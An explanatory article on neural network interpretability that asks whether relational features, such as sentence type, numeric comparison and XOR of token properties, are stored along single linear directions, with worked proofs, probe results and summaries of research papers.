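# Features that may not reduce to a single linear direction: sentence type, numeric comparison and other relations between tokens

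## Features, directions and three meanings of nonlinear

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs, based on examining the numbers inside it. For language models, most of this work assumes that the model stores each feature, meaning a property of a text such as "this is about dogs" or "this is in French", along one fixed direction in a space of many dimensions. If so, anyone who knows the direction can measure the feature with simple arithmetic and strengthen it by adding more of that direction. The assumption has held up well for many features, but it is less clear that it holds for features that depend on the relation between several words rather than on any single word.

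"Is she leaving?" and "She is leaving" contain the same three words. Without punctuation and capitalization, they differ only in word order, so a model that distinguishes the question from the statement must store something about that order. Similarly, the answer to "Is 580 larger than 570?" depends on both numbers, and swapping them changes it from yes to no. A model that answers such questions reliably must store something about each number and combine the two somewhere. This doesn't determine whether the result lies along a single direction, as "about dogs" might.

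### How a transformer holds and combines information

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or short numbers, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds to the numbers in each list. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's original list plus everything earlier layers have added. The list has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The list for one token at one layer is an activation vector, written x. A token therefore has a different activation vector at every layer, and a feature missing at layer 2 may be present at layer 10.

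Attention, one of the two main parts of a layer, moves information between tokens. An attention head computes a score for a pair of tokens, and the higher the score, the more information it copies from one to the other. The score has the form xᵀMy, where x and y are the two activation vectors and M is a matrix of learned weights. This is called a bilinear form. It multiplies coordinates of x by coordinates of y, so the score depends on the pair and not just on each token separately. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) splits such scores into products of features inside Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after a second "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". This is partly because a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at the word "Sally" raises the scores of the heads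 that copy the name forward. When the researchers removed that feature from the score, the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

The other part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one token at a time. It multiplies the activation vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. The nonlinear function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Işık's Stanford lecture slides, *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*, use the name "Michael Jordan" as an example. Suppose attention has already carried "Michael" to the token "Jordan". Let m be 1 if "Michael" is present and 0 otherwise, and define j the same way for "Jordan". A neuron that computes ReLU(m + j − 1) outputs 1 when both names are present and 0 otherwise. The second matrix can then write "plays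 basketball" into the vector. The neuron's output cannot be expressed as a score for "Michael" plus a score for "Jordan", but the MLP still writes the result along one fixed direction.

### Reading a feature from an activation vector

The basic way to read a vector x along a direction w is the dot product, wᵀx, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the products. With w = (0.6, 0.8), the vector x = (3, 4) points the same way as w and gives 5, while x = (4, −3) lies at right angles to w and gives 0. A feature has a direction w if this number measures how strongly the feature is present.

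To find w, researchers usually train a linear probe. They collect activation vectors for texts labeled, for example, as questions or statements, and fit the direction and threshold that best separate the two groups. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can also use interactions between coordinates. Sparse autoencoders don't need labels. They learn a large dictionary of directions and express each activation vector as a sum of a few of them.

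Accuracy is a poor score for a probe when labels are imbalanced. If nine texts in ten are statements, a probe that always answers "statement" is 90% accurate. Researchers therefore often report AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. *One axis and two features*, a write-up of a puzzle from the AI safety education organisation BlueDot, reports AUCs for probes on a small text classifier. A linear probe on one of the classifier's inner layers had an AUC of 1.000 for whether a text was a question and 0.487 for whether it mentioned a country. A small neural network trained on the same activations reached 0.987 for the country feature, so the activations contained that information in a form that a single dot product missed. The perfect score for questions is less impressive because the puzzle's makers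 had trained the classifier to output that label.

A gap of this kind can be misleading. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that a nonlinear probe may combine two simple features that the model stores linearly into a third that the model never computed. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe found. To test that, researchers use a causal intervention, in which they change part of the activation during a run and check whether the output changes as predicted.

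### The linear representation hypothesis

The claim that models store features as directions goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave it the form that most later work uses, in which an activation vector is a sum of features, each scaled by its strength:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i in the text, and aᵢ is the fixed direction along which the model writes it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They adopt a distinction between a weak version of the hypothesis, that models store some features this way, and a strong version, that they store all features this way.

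There is good reason to expect features to be represented roughly as directions. Each part of a layer begins by taking dot products with the activation vector, so a later layer can read a feature along a direction in one step. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* adds that the model would need extra parameters to decode anything more complicated. Exceptions are still possible where another code is useful enough to justify those parameters.

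Work on word vectors in 2013 found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". The pattern was inconsistent. Lee and colleagues note that one popular set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues probed a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. Testing only for colour would have suggested that the model stored the board nonlinearly.

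In the best-known intervention, from 2024, Anthropic researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they held that feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*). Such steering is less reliable in general. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested it on 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat and found it more reliable where examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering direction. Braun takes the failures as a sign that a single direction approximates some behaviours badly.

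The formula above describes how a model writes features, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats reading them as a separate problem. Reading feature i with a probe vector b gives the sum of zⱼ(bᵀaⱼ) over all features j, so every other active feature adds error unless its direction is at right angles to b. A model that stores far more features than it has dimensions cannot avoid some of this error. The paper shows that if k of m features are active at a time, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough for some nonlinear method to recover every feature exactly, whereas approximate recovery by dot products needs a number that grows roughly with k². A model could therefore write a feature along a direction even though no linear probe can recover it, so a failed linear probe does not by itself refute the hypothesis.

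### Three meanings of "nonlinear"

A paper that calls a feature nonlinear may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that "linear" need not mean "one-dimensional". Lee and colleagues add that any such claim makes sense only for a stated model, layer, feature and set of texts.

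In the weakest sense, a feature is nonlinear if it is a nonlinear function of the input tokens. If each word has a fixed score, "Is she leaving" and "she is leaving" have the same total, so no such sum can separate the question from the statement. Scores that change with position work for some features. For example, if the first number counts as its value and the second as minus its value, "580, 570" gives +10 and "570, 580" gives −10. But for some relations, one can prove that no assignment of scores works. A feature that no sum of token scores can produce is an interaction feature. This definition does not determine how a model stores the feature after computing it. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) states the common working view that a feature is often a highly nonlinear pattern in the input that a layer still encodes along a linear direction.

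Truth is a well-studied example. Whether "The capital of France is Rome" is true depends on whether the subject and the attribute match, and neither "France" nor "Rome" is true or false by itself. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) traces this feature through a one-layer transformer. In its analysis, the attention layer writes a pattern for the subject that contains the expected attribute, and a pattern for the stated attribute that subtracts the stated attribute. If the two attributes match, the patterns partly cancel and the vector is short. If they clash, nothing cancels and the vector is long. The difference is in length rather than direction, and the paper proves that no linear probe can separate true from false at this point. The model then normalizes the vector, rescaling it to a standard length.

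An invented example shows why that helps. Suppose the cancelling part has length 0 for a true statement and 2 for a false one, and the vector also has a component of length 1 that is the same for every statement and at right angles to the rest. The total lengths are 1 and √5, so after rescaling, the constant component is 1 for the true statement and about 0.45 for the false one. A dot product with that fixed direction now separates true from false. When the researchers trained such a model in full, linear probes did no better than always guessing the more common label before normalization, but succeeded after it. In Llama 3 8B, a full-sized model, linear probes separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in all the middle and late layers. Adding the difference between the average "true" and "false" vectors tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after misleading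 sentences. The researchers present the small model as a proof of concept and do not expect Llama to use the same mechanism. Whatever the mechanism, truth is an interaction feature that has a direction at a later layer.

A stronger claim is that the feature needs more than one dimension of activation space. For example, if the days of the week are seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at the far right, then Tuesday and Sunday have the same horizontal position, 0.62. No single axis can keep the seven days evenly spaced in a loop, but two axes can. The narrower feature "it is Tuesday" still has a direction, since the dot product with Tuesday's point is largest for Tuesday. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), argues that features of this kind are compatible with the linear picture, provided that they still add to other features and grow by scaling,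 and that most interpretability methods could adapt to them with little change.

Olah is seriously worried only by the remaining claim, that activations are not sums of scaled features at all. If features are linear, doubling a feature's contribution makes that feature stronger. But it is easy to build a code in which doubling produces a different feature. *Codebook Features* (2023) gives the example of a network that takes a single number x and picks the largest of x, 2x − 1 and 5x − 7. The first is largest when x is below 1, the second between 1 and 2, and the third above 2, so one direction represents three features, distinguished only by magnitude.

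Networks do sometimes learn codes like this. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens. The smallest networks, with states of 48 and 64 numbers, stored the token at each position at its own scale, in nested layers like an onion. In these networks, trying to swap individual tokens by replacing a separate linear subspace for each position never worked, but swaps that used the scales gave the right output 83% and 87% of the time. Networks with states of 1,024 numbers did keep a separate subspace for each position, and the linear swaps succeeded every time. This evidence for onion codes comes from small recurrent networks that were short of room, and it does not show that large transformers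 store sentence type or numerical order in this way.

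## Why a relation between tokens can defeat a single dot product

Whether a dot product can detect a relation between two numbers depends on how the activation vector represents them. Suppose attention has carried two numbers, a and b, to the last token of a sentence, and the model writes each as a multiple of some direction. We can then use simple algebra to find which relations a linear probe can detect from that vector.

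### One axis or two

Suppose the model writes both numbers, a and b, along the same direction u. The vector then contains a·u + b·u = (a + b)u. This sum is 11u for both "3 and 8" and "8 and 3", so no probe of any kind can tell from it which number came first.

Copying the numbers with different weights isn't enough by itself to show which is larger. With weights 2 and 1, "3 and 8" gives 14 and "8 and 3" gives 19, but "5 and 4" also gives 14, even though its first number is larger. Opposite weights do work, as in the example of 580 and 570, because the model then writes (a − b)u, and the sign of a − b gives the order.

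If the first number a and the second number b each have their own axis, the vector is x = a·u + b·v, where u and v have length 1 and are at right angles. The probe w = u − v gives wᵀx = a − b, which is −5 for "3 and 8" and +5 for "8 and 3". So "a is larger than b" is a linear feature of this vector, with threshold zero, even though swapping the two numbers reverses the answer.

The directions u and v don't have to be at right angles. The probe only needs a w with wᵀu = 1 and wᵀv = −1, which exists whenever u and v are not parallel. For u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), w = (1, −2) works. If u and v almost coincide, say v = (0.99, 0.141), the second weight has to be about −14, which magnifies noise along that coordinate by the same factor. The model also doesn't have to store the numbers themselves. If it stores their logarithms, log a − log b is still positive exactly when a is larger. Whether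 real models store sizes in any such form has to be measured.

Some evidence suggests that networks keep separate places for separate inputs. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes linear probes that each predicted the number at one position in a six-number sequence from a recurrent network's final state. The probes were nearly perfect on plain recurrent networks but less accurate at some positions on GRUs and LSTMs, two gated variants. Similar probes recovered the subject, verb and object of a sentence with high accuracy. These probes identify which token filled a position, which is weaker than showing that a number's size lies along an axis.

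### Relations that no linear probe can read

A linear probe cannot detect some relations between tokens, even when every number has its own axis. The probe outputs "yes" when wᵀx is above a threshold t. Suppose two "yes" vectors have the same sum as two "no" vectors. To classify all four correctly, the probe needs the dot products of w with the "yes" vectors to add up to more than 2t, and those with the "no" vectors to add up to at most 2t. But the dot product of w with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the two totals must be equal, and no choice of w and t can satisfy both conditions.

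The standard example is exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The "yes" cases (0, 1) and (1, 0) add up to (1, 1), and so do the "no" cases (0, 0) and (1, 1). Any dot product therefore has the same total over both pairs, so no threshold can separate them. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made this limit famous in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, about networks that take one weighted sum and apply one threshold. *The XOR Problem*, a university text, shows that a linear threshold can compute 14 of the 16 yes-or-no functions of two bits, all except XOR and its opposite, equality. In the text's demonstration, a perceptron went through the four XOR cases 100 times and never completed a pass without an error.

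A single dot product fails to detect whether two numbers are equal for the same reason. The equal pairs (1, 1) and (3, 3) add up to (4, 4), and so do the unequal pairs (1, 3) and (3, 1).

To check whether a is larger than b, it is enough to test whether a − b is positive, and a − b is linear in a and b. If a statement comparing a with b may use either "larger" or "smaller", it is true when s(a − b) is positive, where s is +1 for "larger" and −1 for "smaller". This product is not linear in s, a and b together.

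| Statement | s | a | b | s(a − b) | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 is larger than 1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | +1 | true |
| 1 is smaller than 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | +1 | true |
| 1 is larger than 2 | +1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | false |
| 2 is smaller than 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | false |

The true rows and the false rows both add up to (0, 3, 3) in the coordinates s, a and b, so no single dot product can separate them. A probe trained only on statements that use the word "larger" could learn "the first number is larger" and appear to have learned truth. Adding statements with "smaller" would reveal the mistake.

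These proofs also hold when the numbers don't lie on straight axes. Suppose the model adds an arbitrary vector g(a) for the first number and another arbitrary vector h(b) for the second, for example with a separate direction for every number. Then (1, 1) and (3, 3) together contribute g(1) + h(1) + g(3) + h(3), and (1, 3) and (3, 1) contribute the same four vectors, so no dot product can put both equal pairs above a threshold and both unequal pairs below it. Extra dimensions don't help as long as the representation is only a sum of one contribution per token. Equality and the truth of mixed comparisons are therefore interaction features in the strict sense, but "a is larger than b" is not.

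The proof also shows that a linear probe on an additive code gets at most three cases right in each group of four like those in the table. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 75% on a dataset made up of such groups in equal proportions. If a linear probe scores well above 75% on fresh examples of this kind, that is evidence that the model has already combined the tokens by the layer being probed.

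The adding-up method works for every function of bits that has no linear threshold. *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions* (2026) states Elgot's theorem that a yes-or-no function of bits has a linear threshold exactly when no list of "yes" points has the same sum as an equally long list of "no" points, with repeats allowed. When no linear threshold exists, some such pair of lists therefore proves it, though the lists may need more than two points each. The method also has a geometric version. On a plane, the segment joining the two "yes" points of XOR crosses the segment joining the two "no" points at (½, ½), and a straight boundary cannot separate two crossing segments.

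Adding a bias to the dot product and passing the result through a sigmoid or a ReLU doesn't let a probe separate vectors that a plain threshold can't. Garg and colleagues prove this for any activation function σ that never decreases. Since σ preserves order, if σ(wᵀx + c) is positive for every "yes" vector and not for any "no" vector, then wᵀx must be higher for every "yes" vector than for every "no" vector. A threshold on wᵀx would therefore already separate them. Garg and colleagues' result on how many dimensions linear reading needs also holds for such probes.

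A probe whose activation rises and then falls can test whether two numbers, a and b, are equal. So can a probe that squares its reading of a − b, because (a − b)² is zero exactly when a = b.

### How one layer of ReLU neurons repairs the reading

A single ReLU neuron preserves order, but the sum of several does not have to. Two neurons are enough for XOR:

XOR(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

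With no bits on, both neurons output 0. With one bit on, they output 1 and 0, and the total is 1. With both on, they output 2 and 1, and the total is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. Plotted by these outputs, the four inputs land at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). The two "yes" cases share a point that is off the line through the two "no" cases, so a straight boundary can separate the two groups. Ma (2025), in *XOR Problem & ReLU Networks*, recaps the textbook treatment of this solution. *The XOR Problem* gives a version with simple on-off neurons, where one detects "at least one bit", another detects "not both", and an output neuron requires both conditions.

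Testing whether two whole numbers a and b are equal takes three ReLU neurons. With d = a − b, the sum ReLU(d + 1) − 2·ReLU(d) + ReLU(d − 1) is 1 when d is 0. For d = 1 it is 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, for d = 2 it is 3 − 4 + 1 = 0, and for any negative d every term is zero.

For the truth of a mixed comparison, the network has to multiply s by d. If d never exceeds some limit M in size, then

s·d = ReLU(d + M·s) − ReLU(−d + M·s) − d

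The sign s determines whether the formula gives d or −d. When s is +1, adding M keeps both neurons on. Their difference is (d + M) − (M − d) = 2d, and subtracting d leaves d. When s is −1, subtracting M turns both neurons off, so only −d remains. With M = 10 and d = 5, the formula gives 15 − 5 − 5 = 5 for "larger" and 0 − 0 − 5 = −5 for "smaller".

When d exceeds M, the size of the result stops growing at M, but the sign is still right, and truth depends only on the sign. If d is 14 and M is still 10, the result is 24 − 0 − 14 = 10 for "larger" and 4 − 0 − 14 = −10 for "smaller".

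An MLP can carry out each of these calculations in one pass and write the total along a new direction, where a linear probe can read the relation. (The −d at the end needs two more neurons, since −d = ReLU(−d) − ReLU(d).) A nonlinear probe could also succeed before the MLP by doing the multiplication itself, even if the model never combined s, a and b.

### XOR features in trained models

A model that needs a particular relation can compute it this way. More surprisingly, models often appear to compute relations that they have no obvious use for. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, set out to refute the suggestion that a language model storing two features linearly also tends to store their XOR linearly.

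Marks took simple statements about cities, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", along with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. A model has no natural reason to track whether exactly one of "starts with Alice" and "contains 'not'" holds. Yet linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the final full stop predicted this XOR with near-perfect accuracy. Marks then split the statements into negated and unnegated groups and subtracted each group's average vector, which removes any linear trace of "contains 'not'" itself. Probes could still predict the XOR. Probes could also predict the XOR in a different design, where the text ended with "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

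Given the 75% ceiling, these results mean that the model's activation vectors are not simply a vector for the name plus a vector for the negation, and that something in the first 14 layers combined the two. The interaction could be small, though. If the activation vector is x₁u + x₂v + 0.1·x₁x₂r, where u, v and r are orthogonal unit vectors, the probe u + v − 20r computes XOR exactly, since XOR equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. Marks's plots are consistent with a small interaction. The negation accounted for the largest axis of variation in the data and the name for the third largest, while their XOR appeared only at the sixth axis or beyond.

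The effect was also weaker elsewhere. One commenter tried a similar test on another model, combining the Alice/Bob prefix with the sentiment of Amazon reviews, and got above 90% on each feature separately but at most 75% on their XOR. Another found that the small model Pythia-70m beat the 75% baseline only at its last layer and at one point in training. Marks's original datasets had only 1,500 statements each, and some probes on them scored well below 50%. Marks and a commenter traced this to the small size of the datasets, which can leave the training and test halves skewed in opposite directions. A rerun with 10,000 inputs checked for this problem.

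It is not settled why a model would hold such features. One explanation is that later layers can use them, because a layer with both features and their XOR available can read any yes-or-no function of the two with a dot product. But it is hard to see how a model would use a feature for "exactly one of 'Alice' and 'not' is present". Another explanation is that the XOR is a by-product. For example, attention heads might compete to carry the two features, so that the model writes each one slightly differently when the other is present. Marks tested the simplest form of the by-product idea, that random nonlinear layers are enough to produce the XOR, by shuffling the weights of LLaMA-2-13B. Probes could still read the name and the negation, which come straight from the tokens, but the XOR probe no longer exceeded 75% accuracy, so random layers are not enough on that data. Marks tentatively favored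 the view that probes add up weak signals from many useful features that happen to correlate with combinations of the two.

The observation raises a practical problem for probes. If a researcher trains a probe for x₁ only on texts where x₂ is off, x₁ and XOR always have the same value in training, so the probe may rely equally on both. With each coded as +1 or −1, their contributions add in training, but on texts where x₂ is on, XOR has the opposite sign from x₁ and cancels it, so the probe does no better than chance. Real linear probes often generalize much better than that. One commenter suggested that the model may represent x₁ more strongly. If x₁ contributes ±2 and XOR only ±1, a probe with weights in the same 2-to-1 ratio scores ±5 in training and still scores ±3, with the right sign, when x₂ is on.

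Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, gives a mechanism for that difference in a toy model. The network had 100 on-off inputs, with three on at a time, and 1,000 ReLU neurons. Its task was to make the AND of every pair of inputs, 4,950 in all, readable by a dot product. In training, each neuron's input weights settled on one of two values, roughly 0.1 or −0.25. For any two inputs there are therefore four kinds of neuron. Ignoring the other inputs and using a bias of 0.05, their outputs are:

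| x₁, x₂ | weights 0.1 and 0.1 | weights 0.1 and −0.25 | weights −0.25 and 0.1 | weights −0.25 and −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four columns are linearly independent, so some weighted sum of them gives any yes-or-no function of the two inputs. Weights of 4, −4, −4 and 4 give AND. Nobody trained the network to compute XOR, but weights of 0, 20/3, 20/3 and −40/3 produce it exactly. Weights of 4, 8/3, −4 and −8/3 give x₁ alone. The XOR weight vector is about 2.4 times as long as the x₁ weight vector, and probe training normally penalizes large weights, so Newgas expects the probe to favour x₁.

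Suppose a probe reads one neuron of each kind in the table and is trained only on cases where x₂ is off. The smallest weights that separate x₁ = 0 from x₁ = 1 by one unit are 4, 4, −2 and −2. After a shift of 0.2, the probe outputs 0 and 1 on the training cases. When x₂ is on, it outputs 0.1 for x₁ = 0 and 0.8 for x₁ = 1, so a threshold of one half still classifies x₁ correctly, but with a smaller margin. The probe has learned a blend of x₁ and XOR that is mostly x₁, which fits the partial generalization that researchers see in practice.

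The toy model's table leaves out interference from the other inputs, and Newgas notes that the preference can reverse in some settings with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights. Newgas also got a similar pattern with the first layer frozen at random values, which seems hard to reconcile with the failure of the XOR probe on Marks's shuffled network. One commenter on Marks's post ran random ReLU networks on artificial data and found that XOR was readable only when the input carried many redundant copies of each feature. That may explain some of the disagreement, but it is still unclear how much of the XOR signal in a real model comes from training.

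### Do linear interfaces force features into directions?

Transformers pass information along through linear maps. Attention heads multiply the content they copy by a fixed matrix, and the unembedding, the model's final matrix, turns the last activation vector into one score for each possible next token. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that any feature the model decodes through such a map must therefore occupy the same subspace in every context, which for a yes-or-no feature would be a single direction. If this held for everything a model stores, a relation such as s(a − b) would need a direction wherever it appeared.

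Let W be the interface matrix. A feature f is "communicable" if several contexts share a value of it and some fixed weights φ recover it from the interface's output, so that φᵀWx = g(f) in every context, for some function g. With w = Wᵀφ, this condition becomes wᵀx = g(f), so the vectors x for two contexts with the same value of f can differ only in directions orthogonal to w. Saurez and colleagues conclude that the part of x relevant to f lies in a subspace that depends on w and not on the context.

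The definition already contains most of the conclusion, because it assumes that some fixed w can read the feature in every context, and that w is the feature's direction. The definition also needs g to give different numbers to different values, since otherwise φ = 0 would make every feature communicable. The proof's conditions don't determine a unique split of x into relevant and irrelevant parts, because any vector perpendicular to w can be added to the relevant part and subtracted from the irrelevant part without violating them. Requiring the relevant part to lie along w makes the split unique, but then the subspace is just the line through w.

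If a later component reads f with one dot product, f has a direction at that point. This doesn't apply to the truth of a mixed comparison at a layer where s, a and b have separate axes, because no single vector w can read that truth with a dot product. An attention head can still copy s, a and b to another token through one matrix. The copying makes the relation no easier to read, but an MLP at that token can do the multiplication. The MLP's neurons read s, a and b by dot products, so those three need directions. The result of that multiplication needs one only if a later component has to read it in one step.

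The argument is strongest at the end of the network. If a model answers "Yes" or "No", the more likely answer is the one with the higher score. The difference between the two scores is a dot product between the final activation vector, after its last rescaling, and a fixed vector. A model that reliably gives the right one-word answer must therefore represent "the answer is yes" linearly by that point. The answer may or may not be linear in earlier layers. The direction also depends on the answer words, so a model that replies "True" or "False" could use a different one.

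Saurez and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, replacing the usual linear unembedding with an MLP. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, but a linear probe trained on the same vectors reached only about 20%. Chance is about 1%, so some of the answer was linearly readable, but most was not. In some runs the network arranged its numbers around a circle, and in exactly those runs the linear probe also succeeded. The setting is small, but the result is relevant to the earlier layers of an ordinary transformer. Every layer except the last has further MLPs after it, so a feature in the middle of the network may be read nonlinearly. The paper's wider tests on full-sized models don't address this, since they cover subjects such as animals, countries and emotions, with no relations between tokens.

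Saurez and colleagues concede that their result may not extend to attention scores, which are bilinear and so can compute a relation directly. Suppose the last token's vector holds s along one axis and an earlier token's vector holds d = a − b along another. A matrix M that connects only those two axes gives a score of s·d without a ReLU. If each number instead has its own unit vector, all at right angles to one another, setting M to the identity matrix tests equality, giving a score of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

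To turn the score into a direction, the head can divide its attention between the token holding d and a filler token with a score of zero. The softmax, which turns scores into shares of attention, gives the token holding d a share of e^(sd)/(1 + e^(sd)). This is above one half exactly when s·d is positive. For d = 5, the share is about 0.993 with "larger" and 0.007 with "smaller". If the head copies a fixed vector r from the token holding d and nothing from the filler, the last token receives almost all of r when the statement is true and almost none of it when the statement is false. The name-copying heads that Kamath and colleagues studied also score pairs of features, though they don't compare numbers.

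## Sentence type: questions, commands and negated statements

Grammarians sort sentences into types by form. A declarative sentence states something ("She is leaving"), an interrogative sentence asks something ("Is she leaving?"), and an imperative sentence tells someone to do something ("Close the window"). A sentence's form doesn't determine its use, since "Could you close the window?" is a question in form but a request in use. Speech-act theory, developed by the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, calls what a speaker does in uttering a sentence its illocutionary force. *DRInQ* (2026), a work on questions whose meaning depends on context, covers interrogative sentences that warn, insult or invite. It puts seeking information and giving orders in one category, "directives", because both commit the listener to some future action. A probe for "questions" may therefore measure form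 or illocutionary force, depending on how its training texts were labeled.

### Which tokens determine the type

A sum of word vectors that ignores position is the same for "is she leaving" and "she is leaving", but transformers also give each token information about its position. Suppose the last token's vector holds the position of the subject along one axis and the position of the auxiliary, a helping verb such as "is", along another. Subtracting the auxiliary's position from the subject's gives +1 for "is she leaving", −1 for "she is leaving" and +1 for "tomorrow is she leaving". A dot product can do this subtraction, just as it can determine which of two numbers is larger. Word order is a relation between tokens, but in simple sentences like these it is not an interaction feature in the strict sense.

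Attention offers a more direct route. In models that generate text, a token can take information only from earlier tokens. An attention head at "she" can attend to an earlier "is" in the question but not in the statement, so an MLP at that token can write a "question" feature along a new direction.

Longer sentences are harder because the model must work out which auxiliary belongs to which subject. "The dog that is barking can swim" becomes "Can the dog that is barking swim?", but a rule that moves the first auxiliary would wrongly start the question with "Is". *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) describes networks trained to turn statements into questions on examples that fit both this rule and the correct one. On sentences where the rules disagree, the transformers chose the correct first word in a median of 0.03% of cases. ("Linearly" in the title refers to left-to-right word order,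 not to directions in activation space.) *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) tested two models trained on speech addressed to children. Each test compared six versions of a question that varied which auxiliary was placed at the front and which was deleted, and neither model consistently preferred the correct version. These were small networks with narrow training data, so the results are weak evidence of what large models can do today.

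Not every language marks questions with word order. *From MTEB to MTOB* (2024), on classifying languages from their written grammars, lists seven ways to mark a yes/no question, including a particle at the start, middle or end of the clause, a special verb form, and intonation alone. When a language marks questions with a fixed particle, as Mandarin often does with "ma", a single token carries the feature and the model doesn't need to compute a relation between tokens. When a language uses only intonation, the question mark may be the only sign of the question in writing.

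### Shortcuts and paired sentences

In English, a probe on the last token could also score perfectly by recognizing the question mark, even before the model has processed anything. Other shortcuts are less obvious, but researchers can remove each one by using pairs of sentences that share the misleading cue but differ in type.

| Shortcut | Pair that removes it |
|---|---|
| Final punctuation and capitals | "is she leaving" / "she is leaving" |
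| First word | "after lunch is she leaving" / "after lunch she is leaving" |
| Length (commands often lack a subject) | "always close the window" / "they close the window" |
| Auxiliary before subject | "on Mondays is she late" / "only on Mondays is she late" |

In the last pair, "only" forces question word order, so a probe that has learned inversion instead of sentence type will misclassify the statement. *Decoding Probing* (2024) applies the same idea to grammar by feeding a model pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, and trying to recover the label from the activations at each layer.

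Natural text is a poor substitute for such pairs. *Structural Supervision Improves Few-Shot Learning and Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) reports about 1,000 ordinary sentences for each inverted yes/no question in the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank, a standard annotated corpus. At that ratio, accuracy is almost useless as a score, because a classifier that labels every sentence as ordinary would be right about 99.9% of the time.

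### What probes find about form and use

Much of the evidence about sentence type in large models comes from studies of related properties. Early probing work looked at grammatical structure in general. For example, *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) mentions a 2018 study that read the depth of a sentence's parse tree from a single vector for the whole sentence. Newer results suggest that models keep features that help determine sentence type, such as inflection, in a linearly readable form. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) trained classifiers on the layers of 25 models. Linear classifiers identified a word's inflection, such as its tense or number, with roughly 90–100% accuracy at every layer in English, and small neural networks did no better. The word's dictionary form became harder to read linearly in deeper layers, with accuracy falling from about 90% to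 30% in DeBERTa-v3-Large.

Properties of whole sentences can also have directions. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on BLiMP, a collection of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and tested them on separate synthetic sentences. The AUC was 0.97 or 0.98 in six models with one to nine billion parameters. Grammaticality depends on how words relate, since reordering the same words can make a sentence ungrammatical. The subject, verb and object probes in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* also worked on a language model's last-layer vector for the full stop, so that vector encodes who did what as well as which words appeared.

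There is less evidence on questions themselves. The linear probe for questions described earlier was applied to a small classifier trained to predict eight features, including "phrased as a question", for BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*. Large language models do at least respond to grammatical mood. *The language of prompting* (2023) found that they generally did better with instructions phrased as questions or orders than as statements, though neither of those two was consistently better than the other.

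The most detailed study of how sentences are used, *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026), keeps the form fixed by comparing rhetorical questions with questions that seek information. It uses about 5,000 examples from Twitter and 971 from Reddit. Linear probes trained at the last token of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B reached AUCs of about 0.85–0.9 on the Twitter data and 0.8–0.85 on the Reddit data. Probes trained on one dataset reached 0.7–0.8 on the other.

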